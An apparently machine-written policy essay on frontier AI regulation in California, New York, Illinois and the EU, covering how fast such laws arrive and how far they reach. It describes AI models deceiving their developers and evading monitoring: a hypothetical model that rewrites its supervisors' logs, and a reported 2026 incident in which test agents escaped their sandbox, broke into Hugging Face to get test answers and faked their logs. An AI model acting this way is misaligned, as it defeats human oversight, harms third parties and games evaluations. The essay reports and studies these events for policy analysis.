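# The limits of law in making AI companies act responsibly, especially with closed frontier systems

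## What a law must do before it can guarantee anything

Frontier AI law, the body of rules aimed at companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, is new. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first American statute of this kind on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and the European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act, a much broader law. Officials who enforce any of these laws start at a disadvantage because the companies hold the models, the training records and much of the technical expertise. The officials mostly know only what a company chooses or is required to disclose. It is still unclear how far law can guarantee responsible conduct under these conditions.

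### Developers, closed systems and internal deployment

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Legislators need a more precise definition, and the American states have based theirs on computing power. Under California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it intends to exceed that threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the heavier duties apply only to these companies. New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds.

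A *closed system* is a model whose developer keeps its weights, training records and internal versions private. (Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.) Outsiders can use such a model only through an interface, if at all. They can question it and study its answers, but they cannot see the training data, the tests the company ran, or any stronger version that only staff can use.

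*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without any public release. For example, a developer's researchers might use a new model to write code and run experiments while nobody outside the company knows it exists. All three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so purely internal use does not trigger the duties that begin with deployment. The states cover internal use through separate, lighter duties.

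### Duties in advance, liability after harm, and voluntary standards

Some statutes require developers to publish, assess or report certain things, and a developer that fails to do so breaks the law even if no one has been harmed.

Liability applies after someone is injured and sues, when a court decides whether the developer must pay. It doesn't require an AI statute because the law on negligence and defective products already exists, and New York's legislators specified that their frontier law does not limit any rights or remedies under existing law. Legislators can also narrow liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026 and separate from the law that Illinois enacted, proposed to free developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety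 protocol and a transparency report.

Voluntary standards are promises that no statute obliges a company to make. The best-known set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared such commitments with statutes and found much the same core in both: writing and publishing a safety framework, and assessing and mitigating risks.

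A good deal of the content of American frontier AI law began as company policy. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some of the reporting was too inconsistent or too thin to protect the public. The law made the practice compulsory.

### What the four regimes require

California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages risk from internal use. The law prescribes these topics but lets the developer decide the content. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

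The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

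When a developer releases a new model it publishes a transparency report, and a large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. For internal use, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of the developer's own choosing. All frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The category covers

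- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and extends whistleblower protections.

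New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to revise it. The revision brought the act into line with California's, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), whole definitions match California's almost word for word. The differences are mostly about who controls the process. A New York framework must describe the company's approach "in detail". A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. It needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. Large developers must also file a statement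 of who owns them and share the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules and add reporting requirements.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden (2026), identifies the law's important addition as a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The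 developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report. The auditor checks whether the company has met its statutory duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. The other Illinois duties, including a 72-hour limit for incident reports, follow the common pattern.

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different purposes, wherever those providers are based. Many of the duties begin with *placing on the market*, which is when a company first makes a product available in the EU. The Act is binding, and a company may sign a voluntary Code of Practice as one way of showing that it complies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters. The transparency chapter requires signatories to document each model, keep the documents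 for at least ten years and give them to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The copyright chapter requires a policy on the lawful use of protected works. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Signatories with such models must give the AI Office their full, unredacted framework, submit a report on each model before release, give independent evaluators free access and report serious incidents, some within two days.

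The Code goes well beyond the state laws on one point. Signatories promise to proceed with development and release only when they have found the systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, but must justify them and build in safety margins.

These duties begin at different times, and on 5 December 2026 several of them still lie ahead.

| Date | Law | What begins |
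|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53 | The act takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | The Commission's enforcement powers over these models |
| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | The act takes effect |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statements by large developers |
| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act | Duties for models released before 2 August 2025 |
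| 1 January 2028 | Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks and annual independent audits |

Congress has passed no law overriding state AI laws, and attempts at *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, have come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that a pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive. Senate Democrats were still debating their own approach on 20 November, according to the same article.

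### Trust but verify

The thinking behind SB 53 goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which put forward principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the problem this approach is meant to solve an evidence dilemma. Because AI changes so fast, lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that turn out not to work. If they wait for better evidence, society may stay exposed to serious risks.

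California's "trust but verify" approach uses the law to produce the evidence. It leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose their reasons for it. Public bodies are then supposed to check the companies' claims, and what they learn can inform stricter or better-targeted rules.

Analysts disagree about how much verification SB 53 provides. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the statute gives the public "disclosure of intentions" where verified compliance is needed. It notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained mandatory audits, a dedicated regulatory board and prohibitions on deployment. John Bailey defends SB 53's design in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), arguing that mandated transparency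 is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

The two positions are closer than they look, since one can think transparency is a sensible beginning and still doubt that it guarantees much. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The Stanford criticism seems right about verification, because most of what the state receives under SB 53 is developers' own summaries of assessments they ran themselves. The European Commission, by contrast, has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand information from developers and evaluate their models, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Of the three American state laws, only Illinois's gives outsiders a right to examine more than the developer's own documents, and its auditors do not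 start until 2028. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### Five conditions of a guarantee

A law can influence a company without guaranteeing that it acts responsibly. To guarantee that, the law must make even an unwilling company comply, which requires five conditions to hold together. The rule must exist by the time of the conduct, and it must cover that conduct. People outside the company must be able to learn the facts. Someone must be able to prove the breach. The sanction must be heavy enough to change what the company does.

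An imaginary case shows how each of these can fail. Suppose in November 2026 a large developer is using an unreleased model to run internal experiments, and the model begins to alter the logs its human supervisors rely on. The company notices, fixes the fault and tells no one.

California's duty to report critical safety incidents had been in force since January. New York's had not yet taken effect, so the company could not have violated it by failing to report, though the same failure two months later could be a violation.

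It is less clear whether the law covers this incident. The model deceived its developer and undermined monitoring, which seems to match the last item on California's list of critical safety incidents. But that item also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers could argue that altering logs from routine experiments created no material risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and they might win.

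Then someone has to find out what happened. The model was never released outside the company, so no customer, journalist or academic could have seen what it did. The state learns of the incident only if the company reports it or an employee speaks up. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs will have little to report.

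If an employee does speak up, the state has to establish what the model did, when the staff knew, and how far the risk rose. The best evidence is in the company's records, but in this case the model has been rewriting some of them.

Finally, even a proven breach matters only if the penalty is larger than what the company gained by staying silent, perhaps an on-time release or a quarter without bad news before a share sale.

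Some simple arithmetic shows why five fairly good conditions can add up to a poor guarantee. Let each condition hold with probability 0.8, and let the five be independent of one another. The chance that all of them hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one time in three. Perfecting a single condition raises the result only to 0.8⁴, about 41%. To get the whole chain up to 80%, each condition would have to hold about 96% of the time. One bad link does a lot of damage: if the chance of outsiders learning the facts falls to 0.2 and the rest stay at 0.8, the total drops to about 8%.

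These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The real conditions are also not independent, so the law's overall success rate depends on how their failures overlap. If each of the five conditions holds 80% of the time, the law could work anywhere from 80% of the time, if they always fail together, to never, if their failures never overlap and the five 20% chances of failure add up to 100%. With closed systems, for example, learning the facts and proving the breach both depend on records that the developer holds, so a company that keeps poor records, or keeps them from outsiders, makes both conditions less likely to hold.

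## Turning public values into rules in time

A law cannot guarantee responsible conduct before it takes effect, so the first condition is that the law be in place in time. California's SB 53 took effect more than three years after ChatGPT was released. Explanations for such delays date back about a century.

### Why law lags

The American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922) for the delay between a change in material conditions, such as new machinery, and a change in the customs and laws that depend on them. Industrial accidents were one of his examples. Factories injured American workers in growing numbers from about 1870, but states did not start replacing old liability rules with workers' compensation until about 1910.

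David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments struggle to control a technology whether they act early or late. While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's first two frontier AI bills, has described something like this second stage. He told the San Francisco news site Mission Local in 2026 that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download capable models, and he did not call for a complete pause in development.

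The evidence dilemma that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe resembles Collingridge's, but adds the worry that a bad early policy can become entrenched just as a technology can. Some of the missing evidence has since emerged. They report that in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind SB 1047, Wiener's first bill, "hypothetical".

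In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, blamed legal institutions for what he called the "pacing problem". He argued that legislators tend to write statutes as if technology will stand still, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to act.

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, was more specific. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she separated four problems that people lump together when they complain that law has fallen behind, and AI supplies examples of each:

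- New conduct may need a rule of its own. Before SB 53, no American statute told a developer to report that its model had deceived it.
- It may be unclear how an old rule applies, as in the lawsuits over training models on copyrighted work.
- An old rule may cover too much or too little. Many whistleblower laws protect employees who report lawbreaking, but a company that ignores its own safety policy may not have broken any law.
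- A rule may lose its point. The EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, and general-purpose chatbots overtook part of it before it became law.

Only some of these call for a new statute, since judges can often settle how an old rule applies.

Even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would struggle to specify what frontier AI developers must do. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out that regulators and academics can buy a car or a medical device, test it, and use published science to predict how it will behave. But most of the knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies, and no established science predicts what a new model will do. State legislators have plenty of proposals to consider, with more than 1,000 AI bills introduced by mid-2025 (Hadfield, 2026).

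### What the public wants

Polls suggest that Americans want stricter AI rules. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed just over 3,000 adults. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

Polls in autumn 2026 found similar views. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 66% support for more regulation, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also advises campaigners on messaging, so its results are worth comparing with other pollsters'.

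*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, reports another September poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap between national polls, but one covered adults and the other voters, and small differences in wording can change answers considerably.

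Legislators have enacted milder rules than this. The American frontier laws mostly require companies to produce documents, publish some of them and report certain incidents. None limits how fast a company may develop AI. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass. It may also go further than most people want. In a poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans favoured slowing AI development but not stopping it.

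*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by the Columbia University political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, estimated public support in each American state for 39 policies on subjects such as abortion, education and health care. It found that state policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. States were more likely to adopt a policy when more of their residents supported it, but majority support was often not enough. Policy matched majority opinion more often on issues that got more public attention. That may help AI regulation, since Navigator Research found growing demand for the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though it still ranked behind inflation and the economy.

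The comparison is limited because Lax and Phillips studied specific policies that a state either had or lacked, while "more regulation" could mean a reporting requirement or a ban. A legislator who voted for SB 53 could therefore truthfully claim to have met the demand of the 66% who wanted more regulation.

Polls are also weak evidence of settled values. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults called promoting technological innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. Some of them must also have wanted tight human control, but the poll did not make them choose. Gallup's question included a tradeoff, but a vague one. Opinion can shift quickly after alarming news, and there was a lot of such news between Navigator's two polls. Testing whether views are stable would require questioning the same people repeatedly, ideally after they had heard the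 best arguments on each side. The autumn polls do show that a legislator who wanted stricter AI law would have had public support.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly enacted a much stronger law in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut it down. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, set auditing standards and update the definition of covered models.

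California's Legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. In a statement published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions.

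Newsom then appointed a group of experts to study the question. They delivered their final report, the source of "trust but verify", on 17 June 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener expanded SB 53, which had covered whistleblowers and public computing, into a transparency bill based on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 had shrunk by September 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis from that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the cuts. An earlier analysis by the committee describes the bill in July, when the committee strengthened it.

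| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 after July amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer discloses whether it has one | No requirement |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Who can change which developers or models the law covers | State board | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice |
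| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

Other cuts were less visible. The July text would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the final law lets them send the state a confidential summary. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and the revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. At least one change broadened the law, by lowering the number of people a risk must threaten to count as catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

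Lobbying explains some of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had complained that fines for paperwork errors were excessive and that the bill risked exposing trade secrets. They had also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Some of the largest companies spent millions of dollars on a late campaign against the bill, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Anthropic, however, supported SB 53, partly because it feared that competition would otherwise push developers to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes.

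### How much changes during the delay

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, found that the task length at which models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's January 2026 update found faster progress among later models, with a doubling time of about 4.3 months for those released since 2023.

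If a law takes L months and task length doubles every d months, then

number of doublings = L / d.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, about 63 months later. At the historical rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of the tasks AI models can manage would double nine times in that period, growing by a factor of 2⁹ = 512. If models could manage one-minute tasks at the start, they could manage tasks of about eight and a half hours by the end.

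| Interval | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: proposal to enforcement powers | 63 | 9.0 | 14.7 |
| ChatGPT's release to those powers | 44 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| SB 1047's veto to SB 53 taking effect | 15 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The 14.7 doublings are closer to a warning about what would happen if lawmakers began an equally slow law now and the faster rate held. They did not happen, because that rate did not hold in 2021. The second row is arguably the fairer measure of the EU's delay, because the 2021 proposal was about other kinds of AI, and negotiators added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Commission also could not enforce those rules until the Act had been in force for two years, so part of the wait was deliberate, to give companies and officials time to prepare.

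For California, 15 months at the faster rate is three and a half doublings, or roughly elevenfold growth. A former OpenAI employee gave Mission Local a larger estimate of the delay from the veto, saying that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years. That would be five or six doublings at the faster rate. This is one person's guess, and if SB 1047 had been signed, it might have spent some of those two years in court.

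Task length is also a crude measure of danger. A model that can work for eight hours is not hundreds of times as risky as one that can work for a minute. Nor does every rule go out of date each time models improve, and one requiring honest reporting does not. The calculation matters most for rules that depend on what models can do, such as a list of dangerous capabilities or a threshold for computing power.

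### The case for taking longer

Some people think the lag does less harm than one might infer from these numbers, partly because general law already applies. Companies owe duties of care, and they may not defraud customers or investors, whether or not a statute mentions AI. Hadfield notes that plaintiffs have sued over copyrighted training data and over the suicides of young people who used chatbots. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, made the classic version of this argument about the internet in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). He thought legislators were especially likely to make mistakes when a technology was changing fast, and that they would do better to get the general rules of property and contract right.

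This works reasonably well when an identifiable victim can sue. It works less well for a catastrophe, where compensation comes too late, or for a dangerous experiment inside a company that happens to injure no one.

Early rules can also lock in mistakes. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the trade groups warned that small companies could build risky models too, pointing to the Chinese company DeepSeek. The governor's experts had raised the same concern about thresholds based on company size. In December 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, legislators introduced AB 1, which would amend it to lower the computing threshold to 10^25 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). The original threshold became outdated quickly, but legislators were also quick to propose a correction, and having an existing law to amend may have made that easier.

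The best argument for delay is that some of the time goes to deliberation. In the year after the veto, experts wrote a report and legislators drafted a bill, SB 53, that a leading developer supported. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. A more ambitious law might have provoked a longer fight and inspired fewer states to follow.

That defence fits the first nine months of the year better than the last three. The experts reported in June, and the deepest cuts came between July and September. The Legislature removed the audit requirement even though, according to the committee's September analysis, it was in line with the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. If the delay had been purely a matter of weighing evidence, the bill should have moved towards the report over the summer, but on audits it moved further away.

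### Rules that can change faster

A legislature can leave the details to an agency, which can usually amend a regulation faster than legislators can amend a statute. A California agency must normally allow at least 45 days for public comment, but it does not need a majority in both chambers or the governor's signature. The EU took this approach with its computing threshold. The Commission can consider other measures of a model's capability, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the threshold. California twice considered a similar approach, with SB 1047's board and then with the Attorney General's power in the July version of SB 53, and dropped it both times.

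Delegation has drawbacks. Unelected officials decide how much risk is acceptable, companies can lobby an agency as well as a legislature, and an agency without technical staff may copy what the industry tells it. The gain in speed seems to outweigh these drawbacks for something as technical as a computing threshold, but delegation is harder to justify when the question is how much danger the public should accept.

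In SB 53, California settled for a review clause. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents it as a way to keep the law responsive. Every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but these change nothing until the Legislature acts. If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027, the Legislature passes it that autumn, and it takes effect in January 2028, then even if everyone agrees, the change will have taken 12 months, or 2.8 doublings at the faster rate.

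Hadfield suggests putting institutions in place before anyone knows what the detailed rules should be. The simplest is a national register of frontier models, which she, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023. A developer that wanted to deploy an advanced model would confidentially tell the government how large the model was, what data it was trained on, which tests the company had run and what risks the company knew about. The model would not have to pass any test. Commercial customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could take a dangerous model off the market by suspending its registration.

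A register suits the evidence dilemma because it requires little advance knowledge of which risks are real. It is weaker when a company uses a model only internally, because there are no customers to check the registration.

Her more ambitious proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a regulatory market. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a non-state group to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do. Private firms licensed by the government would set the tests and technical requirements for achieving it, and each developer would choose a firm and follow its rules. The firms could update their methods without waiting for legislation, while elected governments would still decide how much risk was acceptable. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient firm. To prevent this, the government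 would need to recognise when a firm's tests were failing and revoke its licence, which requires some of the expertise the market was meant to supply.

California has taken a small step in this direction with SB 813. The law sets up organisations to assess AI systems, with requirements for their expertise and independence, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The scheme is voluntary, so a reluctant developer can stay out.

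### Slowing the technology instead

All of these remedies try to reduce L, the time the law takes. A government could also try to increase d, the time AI takes to improve. This is the idea behind SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main mechanisms, both due to start on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of its computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier research and development. The second would impose a waiting period after a developer last changed a new model's weights. During that period the company could test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate research on the next generation. This delay is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model helps to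 build a better one. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could set further limits, including a minimum share of computing power for safety.

These rules would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the waiting period blank.

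Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they see two weaknesses in it. The first is that the bill exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations. The group thinks a new model under that limit could already outperform older, larger models that had completed a waiting period of several months. A company could then do its research with small models and barely slow down. The group also fears that the bill will come too late. Its members' median forecasts for an AI system that surpasses human AI researchers all fall in 2027, the earliest in May. Even on a quite optimistic view, they expect the bill to provide about a year of extra time.

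Their forecasts may be wrong. If AI improves more slowly than they expect, the same bill would delay useful products and research for less benefit. Mowshowitz, who also supports SB 27, says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he now thinks waiting is the bigger risk. This is Collingridge's problem again, and SB 27 would partly address it by slowing development, which would give regulators more time to learn before the technology becomes harder to control.

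The timetable is tight even so. The proposed start is less than four months after introduction, or about one doubling at the faster rate. A California statute ordinarily takes effect on 1 January of the following year, and one that starts sooner generally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to sign or veto the legislation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

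The bill would also require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power. Independent checks on those reports would not begin until October 2028, so the state would rely on the companies' own figures for the first 18 months of the cap.

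## Writing a rule that covers the conduct

A law that takes effect in time can still fail to cover the conduct that matters. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when, in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's systems. California officials concluded that the event fell below the law's reporting threshold.

The other company was Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had turned off some of its usual safety filters and confined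 the agents to a computing environment without internet access. The agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents faked parts of their activity logs.

Whether a law covers an event like this depends on what triggers the duty, how precise the wording is, and whether the duty applies to a model, a use or a company.

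### What triggers the duty

A company's duty can begin when it trains a model, when its staff start using the model, when it releases the model, or when the model causes harm.

Training is the earliest trigger for a legal duty. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, so the law can apply before there is a product. But nobody knows at that stage what the model will be able to do, so the duty can require little more than general preparation. It may also burden experiments that never produce a usable model.

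A duty that begins with internal use can cover the months when staff work with a model before the public does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often give internal systems fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as the ability to change company code or launch training runs. But internal use may have no clear starting date, because a model can begin as an experiment and gradually become something the company relies on. California and New York both expect large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, so the company could argue that it was not yet using the unreleased model extensively.

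Release is much easier to observe and date. But a duty that began at release would have come too late for the unreleased model in OpenAI's test. Such a duty also gives companies a reason to keep their best models in-house longer, and METR has argued that it encourages them to rush risk assessments just before launch.

Requiring a report only after harm occurs burdens the fewest companies and leaves the least room for argument about whether anything serious happened. But the state learns little from such a report because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, officials would hear about mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage anyway.

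SB 53 uses all four triggers for different duties, but an event can still set off none of them. OpenAI's test came after training, before the release of one of the models and perhaps before extensive internal use, and it injured nobody.

### Model, use or company

Some laws regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. This makes sense when the danger comes from the use, since the same model can write poems or reject loan applications. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working for a customer in any regulated field. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also argues that rules on use impose costs on every business that wants to adopt AI, which can hold back development as much as rules on developers.

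Regulating models puts the burden on a few large developers instead. But a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software, tools and computing power a company combines with it. In July, hundreds of agents ran on two models with some filters turned off. An assessment of either model alone, with its ordinary safeguards, could have missed what the agents did together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore attach the duties to the company. A law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. American regulators already regulate the company in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Company-level duties could cover dangers that are not properties of any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a rival stealing a research secret.

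A spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and a large company might try to avoid it by moving its research into a separate firm. SB 53 deals with the second problem by counting affiliates' revenue, but it is only partly a company-based law. A developer with $5 billion in revenue has no duties under it unless the developer has also trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold.

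### Why computing thresholds go out of date

Legislators chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it was once a fairly good proxy for what the model could do. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains its appeal. Researchers had found "scaling laws" that roughly predicted how much a model would improve with more data and computing power. The necessary chips were scarce and expensive, so regulators could focus on a few companies. A compute threshold also exempted small firms and ordinary users.

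Caputo argued that this link was weakening. Developers were running short of good text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and several had reportedly been disappointed by their latest big runs. They were getting better results from "reasoning" models, which use more computing power while answering a question. That power does not count towards the training total, so the same model can perform much better when given more time to answer, without moving closer to a legal threshold.

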